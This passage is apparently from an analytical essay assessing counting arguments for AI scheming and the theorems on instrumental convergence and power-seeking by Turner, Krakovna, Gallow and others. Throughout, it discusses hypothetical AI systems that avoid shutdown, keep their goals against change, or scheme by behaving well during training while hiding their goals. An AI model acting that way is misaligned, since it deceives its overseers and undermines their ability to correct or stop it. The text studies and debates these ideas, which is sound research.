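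Another method is to pick a point at random along a radius and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at right angles. This chord is longer than a side if the point is in the half of the radius nearer the centre, so the probability is 1/2. A different method is to pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle. The chord is longer than a side if its midpoint falls inside a circle with the same centre and half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

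All three calculations are correct, but they disagree because each spreads probability equally over something different. Spreading it equally over endpoints, for example, does not spread it equally over midpoints.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen devised a simpler case, in which a factory makes cubes of different sizes up to some maximum. Suppose we know nothing else and want the probability that a cube's side is at most half the maximum length. Treating all lengths as equally probable gives 1/2. But a cube with half the maximum side has a quarter of the maximum face area and an eighth of the maximum volume, so treating all areas as equally probable gives 1/4, and treating all volumes as equally probable gives 1/8. Knowing how the factory works would tell us which answer is right. If a worker sets the side length by spinning a fair dial, the answer is 1/2, and if a machine pours a random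 volume of plastic into an adjustable mould, it is 1/8.

Goals are harder to count than cubes because nothing in the idea of a goal determines how finely to divide them. A person listing possible goals could enter "make paperclips" once, or separately for every size and colour of paperclip, and could enter "help people" once, or separately for every view of what helps them. By choosing where to make fine distinctions, she can change the proportion of kind goals on the list as much as she likes.

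Probability can't be spread equally over some sets of possibilities, such as Yampolskiy's endless list of minds. It can be spread equally along a one-foot ruler, even though the ruler has infinitely many points, because each inch can have a twelfth of the total. But if the line never ends, equal shares for infinitely many inches can't add up to 1.

In 2001 Timothy McGrew, Lydia McGrew and Eric Vestrup used this point against the fine-tuning argument for a designer of the universe. According to that argument, the constants of physics lie in a narrow range that permits life, and this would be very improbable by chance. They replied that if a constant could have had any value without limit, no distribution gives all those values equal probability, so the improbability can't be derived from one. A range a billion times wider would also be a negligible part of the unlimited possible values, so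 the narrowness of the actual range can't be what makes it improbable.

The same objection applies to the claim that human-friendly goals are a narrow target, if the set of goals is infinite in this way. Carlsmith accepts in a footnote that the space of goals is poorly defined and seems to need a measure instead of a count. He adds that a real computer can store only finitely many settings of a network's parameters, so those settings can be counted. A uniform distribution over them therefore exists, but this gives no reason to think that training produces anything like it.

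### The argument that networks must overfit

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope tried to show that counting arguments fail even when the numbers are clear. They constructed a parallel argument about overfitting, which means fitting the training data while failing on new data of the same kind. According to this parallel argument, a network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, whereas a network that overfits can do almost anything on data it hasn't seen. More networks therefore overfit than generalise, so we should expect training to produce one that overfits.

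They worked this out for a network that other researchers had trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 such numbers, which gives 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that assign one of those sums to each pair, correctly or not, is therefore 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which is about 430 million digits long.

The researchers trained the network on 992 problems. Requiring the right answer on all 992 removes only about 4,267 digits from the number of possible functions, which is still about 430 million digits long. Among the functions that remain, the share that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. The network learned to add, but if training had picked one of these functions at random, the network would have been useless on new problems.

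Belrose and Pope also ruled out the explanation that networks can't represent the bad functions, because other researchers had deliberately trained networks that did well on their training data and no better than chance on other data. They concluded that training is nothing like picking at random from the functions that fit the data. They applied the same parallel to the hazy argument. Because a network can overfit in many ways and still perform well in training, machine learning researchers expected for years that very large networks would overfit, but they were wrong.

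Sceptics about AI have made a similar mistake. In a 2024 paper, Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that no method of learning from data could feasibly reach human-like intelligence. They began with the roughly 10^270 situations that can arise in a fifteen-minute conversation. Gyges calls this basically a counting argument. He also points out that the problems people want to solve tend to resemble one another, so a method that works on one often works on others.

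Carlsmith replied that the overfitting case proves less than it seems. He argued that it would have been reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability before anyone knew the result, and that learning it didn't happen doesn't make that earlier judgement foolish. He returned to Bob, whose town now has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, as well as a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. If someone guessed from the counts that Bob went to the cinema last week, and he had played golf instead, Carlsmith doubts that this should much change their guess about what kind of restaurant Bob chose.

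Another participant in the debate defended the early expectation of overfitting by pointing to the history of the field. The first networks people trained probably did overfit, and people then worked out how to avoid it. Nobody yet has comparable tested methods for avoiding schemers.

Carlsmith's reply is convincing for a single failure. But if Bob chose the less common kind of venue week after week, for meals, sports and holidays, a sensible observer would stop using the number of venues to predict his choice. Deep learning looks more like this second case, because networks have generalised well in many tasks where almost all the functions that fit the data would have failed. However, developers could see in each of those tasks whether the network was failing and could change the method until it worked, whereas they would have much more trouble noticing that they had trained a schemer.

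Carlsmith also considered the stronger claim that the overfitting evidence shows an inductive bias against schemers. An inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. This argument works only if we can specify what the bias favours. If it favours systems that behave the same way on old and new data, a schemer may qualify, since it pursues the same hidden goal throughout. If it favours simple systems, schemers might be more likely because they can have very simple goals, or less likely because planning a deception is complicated.

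Belrose and Pope had offered some brief reasons to think that the bias works against schemers. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could get away with something. They put the probability that scheming would arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. That figure needs evidence of this second kind, because refuting the counting argument removes only one reason to expect schemers. The remaining probability depends on the other reasons, including the possibility that developers will accidentally reward deception. Carlsmith's report also contains arguments about the path that training takes from one set of goals to another, which don't start by comparing totals.

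### Whether goals are fundamental

A defender of indifference could say that the paradoxes come from applying the principle to the wrong variables. Belrose and Pope discuss a proposal by the philosopher Michael Huemer, who applies the principle only to the most explanatorily fundamental variables. The probabilities for any variable they explain must then be derived from theirs. In van Fraassen's factory, this means spreading probability evenly over the possible values of whatever the machinery sets directly, then calculating the other probabilities from that.

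Huemer's restriction could save the argument about schemers while rejecting the one about overfitting. Suppose an AI system has one part that stores its goal and another that works out how to achieve whatever goal is stored. The stored goal then explains the system's behaviour, so the restriction would allow indifference over goals but not over functions from inputs to outputs, which are behaviour. Someone who accepted the restriction would therefore have no reason to predict that networks overfit.

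Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's view, but to block this reply they denied that goals are fundamental. On their view, which they call goal reductionism, a network learns many rules of thumb that different situations trigger, and saying that it has a goal is a short way to summarise the resulting behaviour. They argued that a fully separate store for goals would be inefficient, because a system ready to pursue any possible goal has to keep information that is useless for its actual goal. Training a whole network for a particular task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts.

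They also doubted that a goal inside a system would control what the system does overall. Their example is a program that plans hospital operations. It uses a language model to generate many plans, scores each one with a network trained to predict malpractice lawsuits, and picks the plan with the lowest predicted risk. They argued that if the program considers enough plans, it will find ones that exploit quirks of the scoring network, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than cunning ways to prevent lawsuits, such as blackmailing the administrators.

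Belrose and Pope argued that the opposite view can lead to absurd conclusions. It led the philosopher Jerry Fodor to attack the theory of natural selection. Fodor argued that a frog that snaps at flies and one that snaps at small black dots catch the same insects when the dots are usually flies, so natural selection can't favour one aim over the other. Belrose and Pope thought he was wrong to assume that there is an exact inner aim to get right. In their view, training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. A critic objected that training can ensure this only for situations like those in the training data. The difference between flies and dots would matter a lot to a frog that moved to a place with many dots and few flies.

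Carlsmith answered that explicit goals explain a good deal of human behaviour. Someone who wants to go to New York buys a plane ticket because she has worked out that it will get her there. If AI systems plan in the same way, he argued, their goals will be real enough for scheming to make sense. In the discussion that followed, the reply in defence of the essay was that it was not meant to deny that some AI systems would be well described as having goals. The section on goals was a fallback for readers who still accepted some form of indifference.

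Carlsmith is right about the plane ticket, but his point doesn't justify the counting argument. Even if a finished system's goal explains its behaviour, the goal is itself explained by earlier factors: the network's starting parameters, the training data and the rule for updating the parameters. Under Huemer's restriction, we would therefore consider those factors instead. Developers draw the starting parameters at random from a distribution they have chosen, and they know the updating rule, so neither requires a principle of indifference. But nobody can yet calculate from them which goals will result.

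### Counting programs instead of functions

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope counted functions, meaning complete lists of what a network outputs for every input. He thinks a sound argument has to count programs or parameter settings instead, since many different programs can compute the same function. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a related 2024 post, likewise noted that people known for counting arguments, such as Hubinger, do not endorse counting functions.

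Hubinger gave the example of data points that lie along a straight line. Countless programs memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. Countless programs also learn the line, even though there seems to be only one way to do it, because anyone can add useless comments to the shortest program. Another commenter made the same point by comparing a network to a program file of one megabyte, or 8 million bits. If a table of memorised answers fills half the file, 4 million bits are free to vary. A general rule that needs a thousand bits leaves nearly 8 million free, so vastly more files contain the rule. Counting files therefore predicts that networks will generalise.

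The same method gives short descriptions of goals more weight than long ones. Suppose that in some language the intended goal takes 5 bits to describe, and 1,000 other goals take 15 bits each. If every goal gets equal weight, the intended goal has a probability of 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. A common alternative is to give a goal that takes n bits to describe a weight of 2^-n, so that each extra bit halves the weight. The intended goal then has a weight of 1/32, and the others have a weight of 1/32,768 each, or about 1/33 together, so the probability of the intended goal is about 51 per cent.

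Counting complete files gives the same result. In a 20-bit file, the intended goal takes 5 bits and leaves 15 free, so 32,768 different files contain it. Each of the thousand other goals takes 15 bits and leaves 5 free, so 32 files contain it, making 32,000 files for all thousand goals. A file picked at random from these 64,768 therefore has about a 51 per cent chance of containing the intended goal.

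But the length of a description depends on the language. In a language where the intended goal also takes 15 bits, its probability falls back to 0.1 per cent. Even if it takes 7 bits instead of 5, its probability falls from 51 per cent to about 20. The lengths in two general-purpose programming languages can differ only by a limited amount, because a program in one can begin with a translator for the other. But a translator would be much longer than ten bits, so this limit doesn't rule out the ten-bit difference that lowers the probability from 51 per cent to 0.1.

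For a trained network, the relevant "language" is whatever makes some goals easier than others for gradient descent to reach. Pretraining on human writing may change that language, because the network then probably already represents helpfulness, and further training might turn that representation into a goal with few changes. The network would also have learned to represent ambition, revenge and many other motives from the same writing.

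In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes defended the connection between counting and simplicity. He argued that a list of possible goals starting with "aardvark" and "abacus" is much longer than a list containing only "helpfulness". Similarly, a program that contains only "the goal is" and then reads whatever random data comes next in memory is shorter than one that names helpfulness. On this view, a goal's simplicity gives no reason to expect it to be kind. Byrnes added that if training picked the single simplest goal, that goal would obviously be bad.

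Byrnes acknowledged that counting programs by length ignores how long they take to run, and that deception takes extra computation because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its story. If training favours fast programs as well as short ones, honesty gains an advantage, though he thought it might be tiny. He also assumed a powerful system that can already plan and deceive. He agreed that if situationally aware scheming is not a realistic possibility for other reasons, counting provides negligible evidence of disaster.

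Carlsmith describes two ways simplicity could matter. A simple goal might use fewer parameters, leaving more for earning reward, in which case developers could look for the advantage in the system's performance. Training might also favor simple goals even when they make no difference to reward. He considers the intuition that schemers have simpler goals weaker than the point that scheming requires extra thinking.

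Hubinger's formal version of the argument starts with an idealised computer that reads its program one bit at a time, with each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. Short programs get more weight because a particular string of 5 bits is 1,024 times as likely as a particular string of 15. He sees this as the correct way to apply indifference. His opponents replied that it builds in substantive assumptions about what is likely, and asked why a result about an idealised computer should hold for gradient descent.

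Hubinger agreed that the idealised computer is wrong about neural networks in many ways, and proposed replacing it with the most realistic distribution one can still reason about. A critic answered that the mathematics of very wide neural networks already supplies such a distribution. Hubinger said this was exactly the sort of counting argument he liked, but that it was hard to connect such low-level mathematics to something like deception. The critic said he had never seen an argument of that kind and challenged Hubinger to produce one. Hubinger's objection to counting functions is correct, and it answers the claim that any counting argument would predict overfitting. It does not establish that more parameter settings correspond to schemers than to honest systems. That is a factual claim about networks, and neither of them gave a calculation to support it.

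### Whether every reasonable measure gives the same answer

Some defenders of counting arguments say that the exact measure doesn't matter. One participant in the same discussion argued that, under every measure that seems reasonable, an AI system would care about things other than human values. This kind of argument is sensible, because nobody has to choose between measures that support the same conclusion. In van Fraassen's factory, a cube with a side at most a thousandth of the maximum is improbable under all three measures, with a probability of one in a thousand by length, one in a million by area and one in a billion by volume.

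It is hard to decide which measures are reasonable. Suppose the factory makes cubes with sides from a millionth of the maximum up to the maximum, and every order of magnitude is equally probable. Then half the cubes have sides at most a thousandth of the maximum. This distribution is reasonable too, and people often use it for quantities whose scale they don't know. So length, area and volume agreed because the three measures chosen were similar.

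Zack M. Davis, who writes about AI and reasoning on the forum LessWrong, argued that if some goals are much more probable than others, what we should expect depends mainly on those probabilities, and we can learn little from the number of goals by itself. Counting works for a lottery because every ticket has the same chance. If someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times and gets 600 heads, almost all possible guesses about the coin's bias are wrong, but the guess that it comes up heads about 60 per cent of the time is very likely to be close.

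His opponent answered that one can always multiply the number of possibilities by their relative probabilities. This is true, and the example above used such weights to give the intended goal a probability of 51 per cent. But the opponent's answer concedes Davis's point, because anyone who uses weights has to defend them, and the existence of many bad goals does not justify the weights.

Davis also objected that the argument would rule out things that already work. There are astronomically many ways to do well in training on images, speech or instructions, and most of them would fail on anything new, but developers still get useful image classifiers and language models. He mentioned an experiment in which varying one detail in a couple of per cent of the training episodes was enough to correct a game-playing system's mistaken goal. His opponent insisted that the unwanted ways of generalising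 still vastly outweigh the wanted ones when weighted by any plausible account of what networks tend to learn. Davis still thought people could lose control of superintelligent systems for other reasons, but he thought a weak general argument would not persuade anyone who knew how well deep learning works.

They may also have been thinking of targets of different sizes. If an AI system has to share human values exactly, in every detail and situation, it is hard to think of a natural measure that makes success probable. If it only has to follow instructions, accept correction or refrain from killing people, many more goals would do. The claim that almost everything misses the target is therefore strongest where the target is stricter than safety may require. Davis's examples, by contrast, use a target that may be looser than safety requires. A classifier that is right 98 per cent of the time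 is a success, but a very powerful system that behaves well 98 per cent of the time might not be.

### Maps, genomes and legs

A similar dispute began online in May 2026, when an essay compared counting arguments to maps. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map because the map distorts areas to show a round Earth on a flat page. The essay argued that describing a complicated mind by its goal alone is also a projection, and that kind minds appear to fill more or less of the space of possible minds depending on the projection used. It cited Bertrand's chord and concluded that nobody can say what a "random" mind would want without knowing how the mind came about.

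A critic replied that the same argument can be made about ways to set out the space of minds. There may be many of these, the critic said, but in almost all of them, minds that value human happiness fill only a small part, and changing that would require building very specific information into the measure. The author answered that this was a counting argument about counting arguments and had the same weakness. That is correct, because a claim about "almost all" ways of setting out the space also requires a measure over those ways.

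The critic then made the argument more concrete by considering every possible setting of an enormous neural network's parameters. Some settings would make the network superintelligent, the critic said, but only a vanishing fraction of those would make it friendly. The author accepted this as a more reasonable starting point but offered a parallel from biology. Of all the possible genomes that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain or other thinking tissue. A person who counted genomes would therefore expect smart animals to lack legs, but natural selection produces legs readily. The author argued that nobody knows how hard it would be to devise a training process that reliably produces systems that don't kill people.

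Like the earlier example of chess programs, the analogy shows that a trait can be rare among all possibilities but common among the things an actual process produces. It is less encouraging about AI than it first appears, because training can act on a system's goals only through behaviour, and a schemer behaves well for as long as training lasts. Natural selection, by contrast, can act directly on legs because they help an animal survive. The claim about blobs is also an intuition about a space nobody has surveyed, though the argument needs only that it might be true.

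The critic gave the initial count little influence over his final answer. He put the chance that a network with random parameters would be a friendly superintelligence at 1 in a number with about ten thousand digits. He raised this to about 20 per cent after pretraining on human writing, and to perhaps 50 after further training. He described these figures as the first that came into his head. He agreed that almost all the work of estimating the odds is in deciding how the details of training change them. Since pretraining moved his estimate so far, he could have started from a very different number and ended in much the same place.

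### A probability or a reason for uncertainty

It would also be a mistake to reject the principle of indifference completely. Carlsmith imagines a town of a thousand people, one of whom is a murderer, and asks how likely it is to be Mortimer P. Snodgrass. With no other information, most people would say about one in a thousand, and a theory of probability that rules out this answer should provide a better one. Belrose and Pope point out that coins and dice obey the principle because people make them to be fair, but nobody designed the town to make each resident equally likely to be the murderer.

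The possibilities in the town are easy to divide up, because everyone agrees on what counts as one inhabitant, and any of them might be guilty. Goals have no equally natural unit. A detective would also stop suspecting everyone equally as soon as she learned who had a motive, and developers already know a great deal about how a network gets its goals, even if they can't yet work out what those goals will be.

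If many different goals would lead a system to scheme, developers can't make it safe merely by steering it away from a few of them, such as making paperclips. They need evidence that their training favours honest systems, or a way of detecting dishonest ones. The hazy counting argument supports that conclusion, and the 2026 essay, unlike Belrose and Pope, accepts that counts provide some evidence. But neither the counts nor the failure of the strict argument justifies a probability of disaster as extreme as 99 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

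People who hope for kind machines can make the same errors. They might argue that an AI system has an even chance of being kind because it will either be kind or not, which applies the principle of indifference to a list of two outcomes. They might also argue that kindness must be easy to learn because it is a simple idea, but this assumes that an idea that can be stated briefly in English is also easy for a network to learn.

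The critic in the 2026 exchange asked the author whether someone can be uncertain without having a probability in mind. He imagined offering an observer in another world, whom our fate can't affect, a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. Almost anyone would accept, and accepting implies giving survival at least a slight probability. The author agreed, but said he would be reluctant to bet at anything near even odds. His position amounts to a range of probabilities, which fits the evidence from counting better than a single figure does. In the example with 1,001 goals, the intended goal had a probability of 0.1 per cent or 51 per cent depending on the language. Finding out which goals a network learns most easily would narrow that range, but counting the goals again would not.

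## Theorems about agents with randomly chosen goals

To prove a theorem about what most agents would do, a researcher has to specify which goals are possible, how much weight each one gets and what decision the agent faces. Informal counting arguments can leave all of this vague. Because a theorem states its assumptions, readers can check whether the conclusion still holds without each one. Several researchers have proved theorems about instrumental convergence, and most objections to these theorems concern the assumptions, not the proofs.

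### Keeping options open

The best-known of these theorems is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021). It concerns Markov decision processes, a standard model of decision-making over time, with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent collects that number whenever it is in that state. A discount rate between 0 and 1 represents the agent's patience. At 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine-tenths as much as a reward now. The agents in the theorem are optimal, meaning they always follow a plan with the highest possible total of discounted reward.

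In the main example, an agent starts at a junction. It can shut down permanently, or it can enter one of two rooms and never come back. Each room has two states. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either state indefinitely. In the left-hand room, it can stay only in the bottom state; it can return to the top state repeatedly but must leave each time.

Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the best an agent could achieve from there, averaged over many reward functions. Let V be the highest total discounted reward available from a state, R the reward for being in that state now, and γ the discount rate. The state's power is then the average of (V − R) × (1 − γ)/γ. Subtracting R leaves out the reward the agent gets for starting there, and the multiplier stops the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently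 and uniformly between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, because the agent receives the same reward for ever, and that reward averages 1/2. A state in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, because the agent can settle in the better of two states, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3.

In the theorem, "most" has a special meaning. Any reward function's rewards can be reassigned among the states in different ways. Most reward functions favour one action over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of these reassignments make the first action better than the second as make it worse.

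To compare the two rooms, Turner and colleagues swap their rewards. An agent can do everything in the right-hand room that it could do in the left-hand one, so whenever the left-hand room is better, the right-hand room is better after the swap. The entries that favour the left therefore never outnumber those that favour the right. Sometimes the right-hand room is better both before and after the swap. Suppose the top state of one room has a reward of 1, the top state of the other has 0.9, and everything else has 0. Even if the 1 is on the left, a patient agent does better on the right, where it can collect 0.9 at every step instead of 1 at every other step. The same method works wherever one action opens up a copy of everything that another action would, and perhaps more.

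Another theorem covers agents that care only about their average reward over an unlimited future. If such an agent could stay for ever in any of several states, then for each of those states, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else. Shutdown is one such state, and because the agent can't leave it, the agent can end up elsewhere only by avoiding shutdown. A robot is also unlikely to stay for ever on one particular spot on the floor, but it can cross that spot and move on. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it better not to die immediately, although most of them are very different from the game's own scoring.

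Turner and Prasad Tadepalli strengthened the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In the example with two rooms, the earlier proof guaranteed that at least half of the entries on every list favour avoiding shutdown, and they raised this to three-quarters. They suggested that for Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million favours immediate death.

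In these models, the best action for most goals can lead to a state with less power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The second action is best for two-thirds of randomly drawn reward functions, because the higher-power state is a detour for most goals. Similarly, a main railway station gives access to more places than a bus stop, but most people in a neighbourhood may be going somewhere that the bus serves directly.

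An optimal agent also knows what every action leads to. By that standard, anybody has the power to win a lottery, because they could pick the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of power for agents that know only some of the plans open to them. They caution that real systems are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power. They acknowledge in a footnote that some goals on a list may be more likely than others to occur in practice.

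### Shutdown and Dreamland

A smaller example shows how much the result depends on what the model counts as a state. Suppose a very patient agent can stay forever in any of four states. One is shutdown, and in the other three the agent carries on in different ways. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, whatever its shape, there are no ties and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore best with probability 1/4, and the agent avoids it with probability 3/4.

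We can replace shutdown with a region of twelve harmless states, in each of which the agent counts sheep slightly differently. The agent can move freely within the region but can never leave it. There are now fifteen states, so the best one lies in the harmless region with probability 12/15, or 80 per cent. But if the agent doesn't care how it counts sheep, the twelve states share a single reward, and the probability falls back to 1/4.

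In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026; earlier version circulated by 2024), David Thorstad calls such a region Dreamland. He argues that defenders of Turner's theorem face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there, the danger is easy to remove, because engineers can tell their agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are similar and value them similarly, they give up the kind of counting that led them to expect agents to avoid shutdown. Thorstad is somewhat sympathetic to the second reply.

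The theorem holds despite this objection. An agent with a separate, independent taste for each way of counting sheep would have more to gain from Dreamland than from a single shutdown state. But there is no reason to expect an AI system to have tastes like that, and the example shows that every agent the theorem covers has them. As with van Fraassen's cubes, the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.

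Dreamland would also be a poor safety device. An agent that wants paperclips would avoid both Dreamland and shutdown because it could make no paperclips in either. This reason depends on what the agent wants, not on how many states there are on each side. It is Bostrom's original argument, and it applies to any agent whose goal requires it to keep working. The theorem's method of shuffling rewards can't establish how many agents have such goals.

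### How agents come by their goals

Thorstad also objects that shuffled values reveal little about real agents. He considers a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her, and gives these outcomes values of 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four outcomes, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. It doesn't follow that he had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal, because nothing in his upbringing resembled shuffling the numbers. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the share of assignments that rank a crime highest, but it wouldn't make him more dangerous.

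This is a sound objection to using the theorem as a forecast, because the model doesn't describe how agents acquire values. Thorstad goes further and suggests that a superintelligence would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But a system could know this and still not care. He reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. Its answer shows that it could identify what a decent agent would say, but leaves open what such a system would do.

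Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add training to the model. They start with all the reward functions under which an agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and assume that the agent has learned one of these at random. More than one kind of goal can fit the same training behaviour. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a system could do well by pursuing the coin or by heading for the end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the system ignored it and went to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

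Krakovna and Kramar then imagine the agent in a state it never visited in training, from which it can't reach any state it did visit. It can shut down or carry on. The rewards of unvisited states didn't affect the rewards it received in training, so shuffling them gives other goals that fit the training equally well. Suppose shutdown is best under one of these goals. In this model the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it could return repeatedly to certain other states. If we swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states, carrying on becomes better, provided the agent is patient enough for repeated visits to count for more than one. With n such states, at least n goals favour carrying on for every goal that favours shutdown. The share of goals that favour carrying on is therefore at least n/(n + 1), which is 75 per cent for three states and 99 per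 cent for ninety-nine.

The proof requires rewards that are never negative. If every state gave a negative reward instead, a patient agent would shut down to avoid accumulating more. But the result depends most on the random draw, which means that what the agent came to value in training has no bearing on how it ranks the new states. Networks don't usually generalise that way, as the one that learned to add showed. Even the system in CoinRun kept heading for the end of the level when the coin moved, which was the wrong goal but not a random one, since it was closely connected with what the system had been doing before. Krakovna and Kramar list the random draw among the simplifying assumptions they would like later researchers to relax.

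By 2024 Turner was describing his own two papers as irrelevant counting arguments, and he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent proving theorems about power-seeking. He blamed a confusion about reward. The agent in his model pursues reward, but in the training of a neural network, reward mainly controls how strongly each update reinforces the preceding behaviour, and the finished network need not pursue reward. A theorem about agents that maximise a reward function therefore doesn't automatically apply to a network trained with one.

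Turner still worries about people turning AI systems into agents and giving them large projects. His theorem might describe such an agent better if the agent searched for the best plan to achieve its task. But somebody would have chosen that task rather than drawing it at random from a list of shuffled rewards.

### Useful means and pursued means

Bostrom argues that since certain things would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent will probably pursue them. Thorstad rejects this inference, as does the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow could make good use of a billion dollars, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take up his time and he might well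 fail. What an agent pursues depends on what it would have to give up, the risks, the alternatives and everything else it wants.

Gallow rejects the objection that a superintelligence could get resources at so little cost that these considerations wouldn't matter. A cost, Gallow argues, is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs would be low is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This is a fair answer to people who claim to know nothing about those desires, but it is less effective against the narrower point that a more capable agent needs less time and runs less risk of failure.

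Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Most people want some money, but few would hurt others badly to get it, and almost nobody tries to take over the world. A tendency to seek some power is therefore weak evidence that an agent would seek all of it, whatever the harm.

Turner's theorem escapes part of this criticism. An optimal agent has weighed everything that its reward function covers, so the theorem covers what the agent does as well as what would help it. But power-seeking in the theorem only means keeping options open. As Thorstad points out, an agent whose goal is to save the whales would also try to be in a good position to save them. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others,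 and they acknowledge that they don't yet understand when power-seeking in their sense would disempower anyone else.

### Random desires over whole worlds

Gallow approached the question more directly by asking what a rational superintelligence with random desires, whom he calls Sia, would choose. In Turner's model, the agent gets the same reward for a state however it got there. Gallow instead gives a value to each complete way the world could turn out, including what Sia did along the way. She can therefore want to calculate the digits of pi and still prefer not to interrupt her calculations to use humanity's atoms for something else.

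He counts Sia's desires as randomly sampled if they meet three conditions. First, every possible world has the same expected value. Second, a world's actual value is as likely to exceed that expectation by any given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. Third, knowing how much Sia values some worlds gives no information about how much she values the others.

Under these conditions, a single decision between two actions produces no convergence, because Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. A bias can appear when she has three or more options. Suppose that the values of all worlds follow the same normal distribution (a bell curve). Two of Sia's actions each lead to one certain world, and a third leads to one of two further worlds, depending on a coin toss. The value of the third action is the average of two random numbers, so it is less likely than the others to be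 either the highest or the lowest. The probability that Sia picks it is about 30 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent for each of the other two. She therefore has a slight bias towards actions that leave less to chance.

Gallow also finds that Sia is biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her choose the first prize. She keeps her desires in two of the three possible worlds. If the values she assigns to these worlds all come from one distribution, there is a 2/3 probability that the best world is one in which she keeps her desires.

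The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait and pick one of four others, similar reasoning gives waiting a probability of 4/5. Gallow shows that this bias, though it resembles Turner's result, isn't a preference for survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. More of her possible plans begin with playing, because playing leads to more decisions. If Sia chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to begin by playing than by taking the safe option.

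Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, better technology or more resources. Improving Sia's mind might even leave more to chance, because she can't foresee what she would choose afterwards. He also points out that a choice favoured by a bias can still be improbable. Someone who has to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. He concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

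In 2025 Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler disputed even the claim that a rational agent tends to preserve its goals. They argued that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it never fails to take the means to a goal that it has. This may be right about what rationality requires, but it helps little in predicting an agent that ranks possible futures by its present goal, as Sia does. Such an agent can foresee that changing its goal would lead to a future it now ranks lower.

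Gallow's condition that the values of different worlds are unrelated is harder to defend. Similar worlds usually satisfy a goal to a similar degree. An agent that wants paperclips will value a world with a million of them almost as much as a world with a million and one, but in Gallow's model, knowing the first value doesn't help predict the second.

Gallow's model makes resources seem less useful than they would be to an agent with a more ordinary goal, because it treats the value of completing a project with a resource as unrelated to the value of completing the same project without it. Suppose an agent, Sia, is offered free tools that would raise her chance of completing whichever project she chooses from 50 to 90 per cent. If she wants to complete a particular project and doesn't mind how, she will take the tools, whatever the project is. In Gallow's model, she is only somewhat more likely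 to take them than to refuse.

Gallow has a reason for separating these worlds, since Sia might dislike using the tools, just as Thorstad dislikes robbing banks. But Gallow's model does more than allow for this preference. It typically makes whether she uses the tools as important to her as the difference between one project and another. Rejecting this condition doesn't restore Turner's counts either, because agents that value similar states alike find Dreamland no more attractive than a single shutdown state.

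### When convergence predicts behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) drops the independence condition. His weaker assumptions are that the distribution over goals treats all outcomes alike, leaves every possible goal some chance of occurring, and gives zero probability to agents that value every outcome equally. Each plan open to an agent gives it a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities for the final outcomes. Tarsney counts an agent as having more power in one situation than in another if it has a wider range of lotteries to choose from.

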